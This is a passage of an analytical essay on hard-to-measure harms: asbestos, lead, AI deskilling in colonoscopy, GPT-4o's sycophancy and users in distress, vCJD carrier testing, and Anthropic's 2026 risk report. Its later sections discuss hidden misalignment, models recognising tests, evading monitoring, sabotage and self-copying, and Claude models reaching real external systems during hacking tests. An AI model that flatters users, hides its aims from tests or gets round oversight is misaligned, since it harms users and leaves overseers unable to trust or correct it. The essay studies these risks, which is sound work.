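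Asbestos also counts against the broadest version of the claim about measurement. British exposure fell in the 1970s, when the register was recording only a few hundred mesothelioma deaths a year, so people acted long before most of the harm was visible. They had other warnings, since asbestos workers also suffered from lung cancer and other lung diseases. But cutting exposure did nothing for the men who had already inhaled the fibres. Hodgson's team expected 90,000 mesothelioma deaths between 1968 and 2050, with 65,000 of them after 2001.

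### Why estimates of lead deaths differ so much

Mesothelioma is so rare in people never exposed to asbestos that researchers can attribute nearly every case among asbestos workers to their exposure. But lead contributes to heart and artery disease, which has many other causes and kills almost 20 million people a year, so researchers can't identify the individual deaths lead caused and have to estimate the total with a model.

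The Global Burden of Disease study estimated that lead exposure caused 850,000 deaths in 2019, according to WYSO's *A new study says the global toll of lead exposure* (2023). In 2023, a study by Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, partly funded by the World Bank, estimated 5,545,000 deaths for the same year. Healio (2023) gives their range as 2.3 million to 8.3 million.

The Global Burden of Disease figure included only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure, the best-established way that lead kills. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana applied a model based on American data to the whole world. Their model also covers other ways, such as hardening of the arteries.

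Suppose 1,000 people in a town die of heart disease in a year, and lead has raised everyone's risk by 20%. Without lead, 833 people would have died (1,000 ÷ 1.2), so lead caused 167 deaths. If higher blood pressure accounts for only 3 of the 20 percentage points, a researcher who counts only that effect will attribute 29 deaths to lead and miss the other 138.

Michael Brauer, who oversaw the 2019 round's lead estimates, questioned the higher number but agreed that deaths from lead deserved attention. His team was already preparing to raise its figure to 1.57 million. A later study led by the same institute estimated 3.5 million deaths for 2023. Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally* reports that the study counted harm through routes other than blood pressure and estimated the lead in people's bones, which reflects a lifetime of exposure. Blood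 lead fell as countries phased out leaded petrol, but the study estimates that bone lead did not peak until about 2001.

The institute's new figure is about four times its old one and lies within Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's range. If it is roughly right, the study had missed most of the deaths because it counted only the best-established route. That would be a clear case of a strict rule about what to count making a slow harm look small.

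The higher figures could also be wrong, since both apply American data to countries with different diets, health care and sources of lead. *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*, a position paper from the European Society of Hypertension, criticises an earlier American estimate of 412,000 deaths a year for using blood samples from 1988 to 1994 and ignoring the sharp fall in blood lead afterwards, which inflated the result. When researchers analysed samples from 1999 to 2020 and allowed for the fall, they found no association between blood lead and deaths from all causes. The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* concludes "Probably, Yes", but says the causal evidence is weaker for heart disease than for damage to children's thinking.

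Even the estimates for children depend on what counts as a case. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana calculated that children under five lost a combined 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019, with an average loss of 5.9 points per child in low- and middle-income countries. The Global Burden of Disease study counted a loss only if it took a child below the threshold for intellectual disability, so a child whose IQ fell from 105 to 99 added nothing to its total. Philip Landrigan, a paediatrician whom WYSO quotes, says a routine examination might miss such a drop, even though the drop makes a child more likely to struggle at school.

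Landrigan's early research on children contributed to the American decision in the 1970s to ban lead from petrol and paint. The United States therefore acted on one harm from lead decades before anyone estimated another that may be larger.

### How AI could do slow harm

Some researchers think that AI could do its greatest damage in this gradual way. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that governments and companies need people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. This need gives ordinary people some power even where the law gives them little. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and productive.

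If AI systems can do more of people's work at a lower cost, each company and ministry has a reason to hand over a little more, and those that hold back fall behind. Each step may look like an improvement, but as institutions need people less, people lose leverage over them. Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. For example, a company that earns its money with AI labour could spend some of it influencing laws meant to protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence this way, even if no AI system deceives anyone or seizes power.

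In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, where one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones. In accumulative risks, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken society over the years, until a shock that it could once have survived brings it down.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in an event that could be dated, whereas gradual disempowerment might not. California's single-incident rule could cover that event if it took a listed form, but would miss the years of weakening that made it so destructive. OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion could in principle cover a permanent loss of human influence, but someone would have to show, while there was still time to prevent the loss, that it would be permanent.

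The most serious objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people can keep power without being useful. In most democracies, pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and have a lot of influence. If AI systems reliably did what their owners and voters wanted, everyone might end up like a comfortable pensioner. A defender of the paper would reply that pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers. Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxes. Many of them treat their citizens badly, but Norway does not, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. That suggests the outcome depends partly on how well institutions hold up when government revenue no longer comes from the public, which is hard to predict.

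Kasirzadeh's account depends on harms building up faster than society repairs them. Hodgson's team faced a similar question when deciding whether the lungs clear asbestos. They could estimate the effect of each answer on future deaths and compare both with import records. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how quickly public trust or a labour market recovers from damage by AI. Societies do repair damage through new laws, jobs and habits, so a long list of small harms doesn't by itself show that the harms are accumulating.

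### Whether doctors lose skills when they use AI

If people become worse at a task after handing it to AI, they will find it harder to take back. This part of the argument is easier to test, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so clinics judge doctors partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

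*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was part of a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

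Before the doctors started using AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 22.4% (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

After the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it. Detection had been higher than both figures before the clinics had any AI, but comparing only these two would suggest that AI had improved it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may have overstated AI's benefits for this reason. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical review of the study, responds that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group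 had been using AI.

The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which Zhou considers an important gap. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those clinics had partly been lucky in the first period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so if the doctors missed more growths, the additional ones were probably less dangerous.

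A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

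| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After access ended, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start. For experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth, but not with the 31% fall that the Polish study found.

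The two studies don't quite contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. The trial also ignored the smallest growths, and the less experienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss. Practice could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unassisted detection. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results a "reassuring signal".

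*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Because that result is uncertain and a larger trial weighs against it, it is too early to say that AI makes doctors worse at finding growths. Both studies covered a narrow visual task over a fairly short time, and neither can show what happens to doctors who never learn to work without AI.

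### Who records exposure to AI

Forecasts of mesothelioma improved when researchers could estimate exposure. For AI, the nearest equivalents to exposure would be how much people use it, how many decisions they delegate to it and how much they rely on it.

| What researchers can measure for asbestos | Nearest equivalent for AI | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | Use: how often people turn to AI, and for what | AI developers |
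| Workers' job histories | Delegation: which decisions people let AI make, and how often anyone overrules it | Employers and public bodies |
| Fibres in the lungs | Reliance: how well people do the task without AI | Researchers who test them |

Use is the easiest to measure because developers already have the logs, but it is a weak guide to the danger. A student who asks an AI system to check an essay may send as many messages as one who asks it to write the essay. Measuring delegation would be more informative, but the records are scattered across employers, who have little reason to compile or publish them. The EU code requires developers to monitor models after release, which could provide some of this information, but the duty does not extend to the organisations that use the models.

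Reliance is probably the most useful of the three, and it requires a deliberate test. The Polish study was possible because the clinics had records from before they adopted AI and the trial kept some days free of it. Other organisations could occasionally switch AI off and record how staff perform. They would need to start early, since a baseline from before AI is hard to reconstruct once everyone uses it.

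Exposure data alone would not be enough, however, because a gradual loss of human influence has no agreed endpoint comparable to a disease or death. Pathologists can usually establish whether someone had mesothelioma, so researchers could fit a curve linking years of asbestos exposure to deaths. Lead also has a clear endpoint in death, although researchers disagree about how many heart deaths to attribute to it.

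Suppose that in 2035 a town council accepts an AI system's budget proposals 98% of the time, and the budgets are better than the ones councillors used to write. Some residents might say the town no longer governs itself, while others might say it has hired an excellent adviser that it can dismiss at any time. Testing whether the councillors could still write a budget themselves would help, but residents might also disagree about whether that ability matters if nobody wants to use it. Researchers could therefore measure the council's use of AI exactly and still have no rate of harm to compare it with.

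## GPT-4o's flattery: good scores and testers' doubts

OpenAI faced a more ordinary version of this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had plenty of data on the update, but none of it measured sycophancy. Some of its testers had sensed a problem before the release, but the scores were good and the company released the update.

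### How training rewarded flattery

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a doubtful business. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the older signals and 3 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If user feedback has a fifth of the weight, the honest answer wins 7.0 to 5.8. If it has half the weight, the flattering answer wins 7.0 to 5.5, so training can produce a flattering model even if nobody wants one.

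OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes, including the new signal, fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

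### What the release tests covered

The May account also describes OpenAI's checks before a release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
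| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

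OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The Preparedness Framework did not require tests for these risks either, and OpenAI removed persuasion from it that same month.

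Counting thumbs-up ratings was a more serious flaw in the user trial than a missing measure, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn those ratings. A flattering answer could raise both the model's reward in training and its score in the trial, so the trial was not an independent check on the training. More daily visits also counted in the update's favour, whether people came back because ChatGPT was useful or because it praised them.

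OpenAI wrote that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Employees who spoke to the Times remembered a clearer warning. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The difference matters because it is harder to excuse managers for ignoring a named problem than for ignoring vague unease.

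In either version, measurability affected the decision. OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the tests and the trial looked good. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Users complained as soon as the update was out. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that more than one recent update was at fault and called the result "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't restore an even earlier version because it would have lost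 gains in maths, science and coding.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In the May account, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch if proxy measures or qualitative signals pointed to problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials looked good. This is almost the opposite of requiring risks to be measurable.

OpenAI has since made more of this behaviour measurable. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes a sycophancy score (lower is better). The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast version scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both scores, some of the improvement on the fixed test could come from the model learning what that grader rewards.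 The trouble with thumbs-up ratings began in roughly the same way.

OpenAI soon relied on its tests when it made GPT-5 friendlier. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes its announcement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but complains that "Great question!" was appearing in answers where it hadn't before. OpenAI had intended small touches of that kind, and people can reasonably disagree about whether they are friendly or flattering.

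None of this shows whether a tester's doubts can now stop a launch. The best evidence that a model's behaviour can block anything comes from GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it widely. Those tests are formal, so they fulfil only part of the promise.

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), tests before the release showed the model doing slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on difficult conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. Early measurements with real users also suggested a decline on emotional reliance but a small improvement on mental health, both with wide margins of error. The model still beat the August version of GPT-5 on both subjects. The release didn't clearly break the promise,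 since OpenAI had not said that every decline would stop a launch. The addendum contains only scores, so outsiders can't tell whether any tester objected. If OpenAI did block a launch because of a tester's doubts, the public might never find out.

### Counting users in distress

Flattery may reinforce the delusions of someone who is losing touch with reality. In March 2025, before the April update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Yet the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

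The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. Like reports from clinics, this count includes only the cases that came to the attention of someone recording them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the case of Allan Brooks, who had come to believe in May 2025 that the fate of the world was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. So at least some tools for detecting this behaviour existed, even if nobody used them on his conversations at the time.

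In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI used a sample of conversations to estimate how many users showed such signs. The percentages here are OpenAI's, and the last column applies them to the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
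| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in method greatly affect counts of something so rare. Suppose a detector checks a million users, correctly flags 400 who show signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flags 300 others. It flags 700 users, or 0.07%, whether the true number with signs is 500 or 1,000. OpenAI explained the trade-off between missed cases and false flags but gave no error rates for its detector, so readers can't work out how wrong the estimates might be.

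The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many would be psychotic or suicidal in any given week even without it, and some of them may have found it helpful. To measure harm, researchers would need to compare groups, such as similar people who do and don't use chatbots. If OpenAI had been looking for signs of distress in April, it might have been able to compare the few days of the release with the weeks before.

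The numbers led OpenAI to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Clinicians also compared the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5, depending on the subject. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on which answers were acceptable, so even expert judgement is a fairly rough measure here.

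Later tests cover longer conversations. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child safety group Common Sense Media had found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but unable to detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. In February, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI announced tests that simulate extended conversations. It gave no new estimates of users in distress, though ChatGPT had grown to more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares estimated in October still held, about 630,000 of them would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. By September OpenAI was using simulated users who react to the model's replies, and it checked every reply instead of only the last. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

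Independent figures are scarcer. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports on a study at a large medical centre, where 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases were people having their first episode of psychosis. That helps identify who may be vulnerable, but it can't show how common the problem is among ChatGPT's users.

Outside testers have also been harsher than OpenAI about its protections for teenagers. OpenAI reported in September that Astra beat Sol on all six of its tests for users under 18. A month later, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report of failures in the alerts meant for parents. Both assessments could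 be right, because a model can improve on its predecessor while the product still fails too often.

### Too few tests or too much trust in them

The simplest reading of the April episode is that OpenAI measured too little. Flattery was not especially hard to test, since Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own. Such a test would probably have caught the problem and given leaders who trusted numbers a numerical reason to wait. OpenAI drew much the same lesson and hurried to finish its tests.

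But a test detects only the problem it was built for. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it could measure flattery but had no finished test for emotional dependence, which it called "particularly challenging to measure". It later ran new tests on the August 15 version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 27.3% of that version's answers on mental health were acceptable, as were 50.7% of those on emotional reliance, compared with 92.6% and 97.6% for the October version. The August scores look worse than they should because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. GPT-5 was probably safer than the model it replaced, so delaying it might have done harm. Still, GPT-5's good score for flattery did not mean that it was safe for people with delusions.

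When no test exists for a problem, the weight a warning deserves depends on how often the testers are right, so adding more tests would not settle that question either. Managers can reasonably overrule testers who call eight of every ten updates slightly off when only one turns out badly, but doing so is reckless if the testers object to just two in ten and one of those turns out badly. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its May account, but it didn't say how often its testers had objected to them. Without that record, it is hard to tell whether the company was biased towards numbers or sensibly discounting hunches.

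The decision to restore the March version is better evidence of bias. By then the flattery was public knowledge, so nobody could dismiss it as a tester's hunch. OpenAI still chose a version with measured gains in maths and coding and a known flaw that it couldn't yet score. It may have thought those gains mattered more to users than the flaw did.

Commercial pressure also explains some of this. If OpenAI's leaders had relied only on test scores, GPT-5.1's slightly worse results should have counted against releasing it. They may have, but the decline was small and uncertain, so it might not have been enough to prevent the release. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the month before the release, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

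Before the April release, OpenAI also had reason to doubt that more daily visits meant a better product. In autumn 2024 it had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study didn't prove that heavy use was harmful, because lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more. OpenAI still counted more daily visits as a success in the April trial.

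## Silent infection and hidden misalignment: what a clean test shows

ChatGPT's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but a person can carry the infection that causes variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) for years without symptoms. vCJD is a fatal brain disease that people caught mainly by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). Most exposure in Britain happened in the late 1980s and early 1990s. By 2020 doctors had identified only 178 cases in the United Kingdom, but silent carriers might still infect others through donated blood, donated organs or surgical instruments. Health officials therefore wanted to know how many carriers there were.

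In a carrier of variant CJD, abnormal prion protein builds up in the appendix and tonsils before it reaches the brain. Researchers have found it in appendices at least two years before symptoms began, according to *Public health risks from subclinical variant CJD*. Hospitals store tissue from appendices removed for unrelated reasons, so researchers could test people who had never shown signs of the disease.

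The largest survey of people exposed to BSE, published in 2013, found the abnormal protein in 16 of 32,441 appendices. *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices* (Gill, Spencer and colleagues, 2020) gives the rate as 493 per million people, or about one in 2,000, with a 95% range of 282 to 801. At that rate, 10 million people from the generations surveyed would include about 4,900 carriers, while the whole country had 178 patients.

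Nobody knows how many of the carriers will fall ill. None of the 16 samples came from a known patient, and researchers removed all identifying details before the experts judged the samples. This let the researchers use the tissue without asking each patient for consent, but it also means they can't follow up the carriers.

The carriers also differ genetically from the patients. Everyone inherits two copies of the prion protein gene, and at one position each copy has one of two versions, M or V. All but one of the recorded patients had two copies of M, according to *Conservation of vCJD Strain Properties After Extraction and In Vitro Propagation*. V was more common among the carriers than in the British population. People with V may take longer to fall ill, or may never fall ill.

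### A control group with positives

If BSE caused the positive results, appendices from people who had never been exposed to it should test negative. Gill and colleagues checked this using appendices removed before 1980 and appendices from people born since 1996, when measures to protect the food supply were in place. To show a clear difference from the exposed generations, they needed to find no more than about two positives in 20,000 samples, but they found seven in 29,516.

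| Survey | Appendices tested | Positive | Rate per million (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: operations from 1995 to 1999 | 12,674 | 3 | 237 (49–692) |
| Second: people born from 1941 to 1985 | 32,441 | 16 | 493 (282–801) |
| Control: operations from 1962 to 1979 | 14,692 | 2 | 136 (16–492) |
| Control: people born in 1996 or later | 14,824 | 5 | 337 (110–787) |

The combined rate in the control groups was about half the rate in the second survey, but chance could explain the difference. People may have eaten infected beef over a longer period than anyone had thought. Both positives in the older tissue came from operations between 1977 and 1979, and all five in the younger group came from people born between 1996 and 2000. All seven therefore came from the years closest to the epidemic, though chance could easily have produced that pattern too. Alternatively, a few people may have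 this abnormal protein for reasons unrelated to BSE and never develop vCJD. *Variant CJD*, a review of 25 years of research, calls the control results "difficult to interpret".

Britain has kept up what Gill and colleagues describe as expensive precautions against passing on the infection, even though officials couldn't tell how many people would fall ill. This counts against the broad claim that governments ignore what they can't measure. However, vCJD had already killed people, which probably made the silent infection easier to take seriously.

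### What zero positives can rule out

Even a survey that finds no cases can limit how common they are. Suppose each person tested has the same chance r of being a carrier, independently of the others, and the test never misses one. The chance that n people all test negative is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is usually taken to be the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

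(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 people all test negative, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/300, or 1%.

*The First Evaluation of Proteinase K-Resistant Prion Protein* reports that researchers in South Korea tested the appendices of 86 patients by a different laboratory method and found no abnormal protein. The upper bound on the Korean rate is 3 ÷ 86, or about 3.5%, some 70 times the British estimate. If Koreans had carried the protein at the British rate, a sample of 86 would still have come back clean about 96% of the time. Researchers would need about 6,100 appendices, all clean, to conclude that the Korean rate was below the British one.

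In the British control groups, none of the 8,827 appendices removed in 1976 or earlier was positive. By the same rule, the upper bound is 340 per million, which is higher than the rate in the control groups as a whole. The clean results from the earlier years therefore don't show whether the protein occurs without BSE.

If the test misses some carriers, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (n × s), where s is the test's sensitivity. A test that catches half the carriers doubles the bound. Laboratories find the protein in the lymphoid tissue of about 95% of vCJD patients, but nobody knows how sensitive the test is in someone infected a year ago.

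For an AI model, each test run can count as one trial. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent runs, the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handles 10 million similar tasks a day could still behave badly 3,000 times daily. The bound holds only if the model behaves in use as it does in tests.

### How much a clean test should change a belief

The 3 ÷ n rule puts an upper bound on how often something happens. But people often want to know whether a model has hidden aims at all, and what they can conclude from a clean test depends on how likely hidden aims seemed beforehand.

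Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are misaligned. A test catches half of the misaligned ones and never raises a false alarm. Fifty misaligned models then pass, along with all 900 of the others, so the chance that a model which passed is misaligned is 50 ÷ 950, or about 5.3%. If the test catches only 10 of the 100, the chance is 90 ÷ 990, or about 9.1%, hardly less than the 10% at the start. In general, with a prior probability p and a sensitivity s:

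probability after a clean test = (1 − s)p ÷ (1 − sp)

| Share of misaligned models the test catches | Chance after a clean test, if it was 10% before | Chance after a clean test, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

Two people can see the same clean result and reasonably disagree about what it means, either because they started with different views of the danger or because they trust the test to different degrees. Better data on misalignment in general would help with the first disagreement. Resolving the second requires finding out how often the test fails.

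Repeating a test helps only if it doesn't fail in the same way each time. If a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, passing two independent tests that each catch half of misaligned models would lower that chance to 2.7%. But models can sometimes recognise tests. If half of the misaligned models recognised every test and behaved well, the chance could never fall below 5.3%, however many tests the model passed.

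### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic had to reason about hidden misalignment without knowing how sensitive its tests were. Its August 2026 risk report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, known only as Model 2, that the company uses internally. Anthropic considered whether a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them and make a later catastrophe more likely. It listed eight ways this could happen, such as sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of future models or copying itself to outside computers.

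Anthropic defined misalignment as a property of the computation inside a model, which may have no visible effect. It divided the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The risk from each is the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. Anthropic mostly described these quantities in words, such as "low" or "somewhat unlikely".

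Much of the argument depends on the first of its eight main claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the people and tools that oversee them. Anthropic's evidence includes tests in which models struggled to reason without revealing their thoughts or to disguise their actions. If the claim is true, a misaligned model would probably have been detected, so clean results are good evidence against misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if this one is false.

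Anthropic judged severe, widespread and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" by combining four weaker arguments. It thought two of them made such misalignment unlikely and the other two only somewhat unlikely. The combined verdict would follow if the arguments failed independently of one another, but they overlap. For example, Anthropic's earlier models seemed safe partly because nobody caught them plotting, which is reassuring only if Anthropic would have caught them.

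It also argued that it would probably catch a model trying to do serious damage, because the model would have to try many times. The 3 ÷ n rule partly supports this. If monitoring has only a 5% chance of catching each attempt, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 independent attempts. But it has only a 5% chance of catching a model that tries once, and less if the model waits until nobody is monitoring it.

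In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic would probably have noticed widespread misalignment, but rejects the claim that it would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm from misalignment it had missed. A misaligned model that went undetected in every test would probably also be good at avoiding detection afterwards. Suppose the chance of such a model is 2% and monitoring normally prevents 80% of the harm. Multiplying 2% by the remaining 20% gives 0.4%. But if monitoring would prevent only 20% of the harm from a model this good at hiding, the result is 1.6%, four times as high.

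Mowshowitz also doubts that passing an alignment test means much when the developer knows what the test measures, since the developer may unintentionally train the model to score well. A review by Claude that Anthropic published in the same report includes this concern too.

Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from very low to low because it had become less certain, although its claims pointed to a very low risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had judged the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the rating was still very low in February and that the company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

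### Break-ins that Anthropic found late

Those incidents give some evidence of how much Anthropic's monitoring misses. During hacking tests, Claude models gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no access to the internet, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic found three such incidents in July 2026, when it searched about 141,000 records of test runs. Mowshowitz points out that it noticed them only because OpenAI's incident that month prompted it to check past runs, which counts against an argument that Anthropic would notice if something went badly wrong.

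The July search missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company came across them in August while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

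The larger search is like a house-to-house survey done after clinics have reported their cases, and its result is fairly reassuring. But finding all four known incidents again is limited evidence that the search is thorough, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than others, since earlier searches had already found them.

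The fourth incident also shows how a clean record can mislead reviewers. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Opus 4.6 in March, it was somewhat more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This was reasonable evidence about public use, but METR could not account for the January break-in, which Anthropic had not yet discovered.

### Why METR agreed with a rating it thought poorly supported

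On October 20, METR published its review of the misalignment part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

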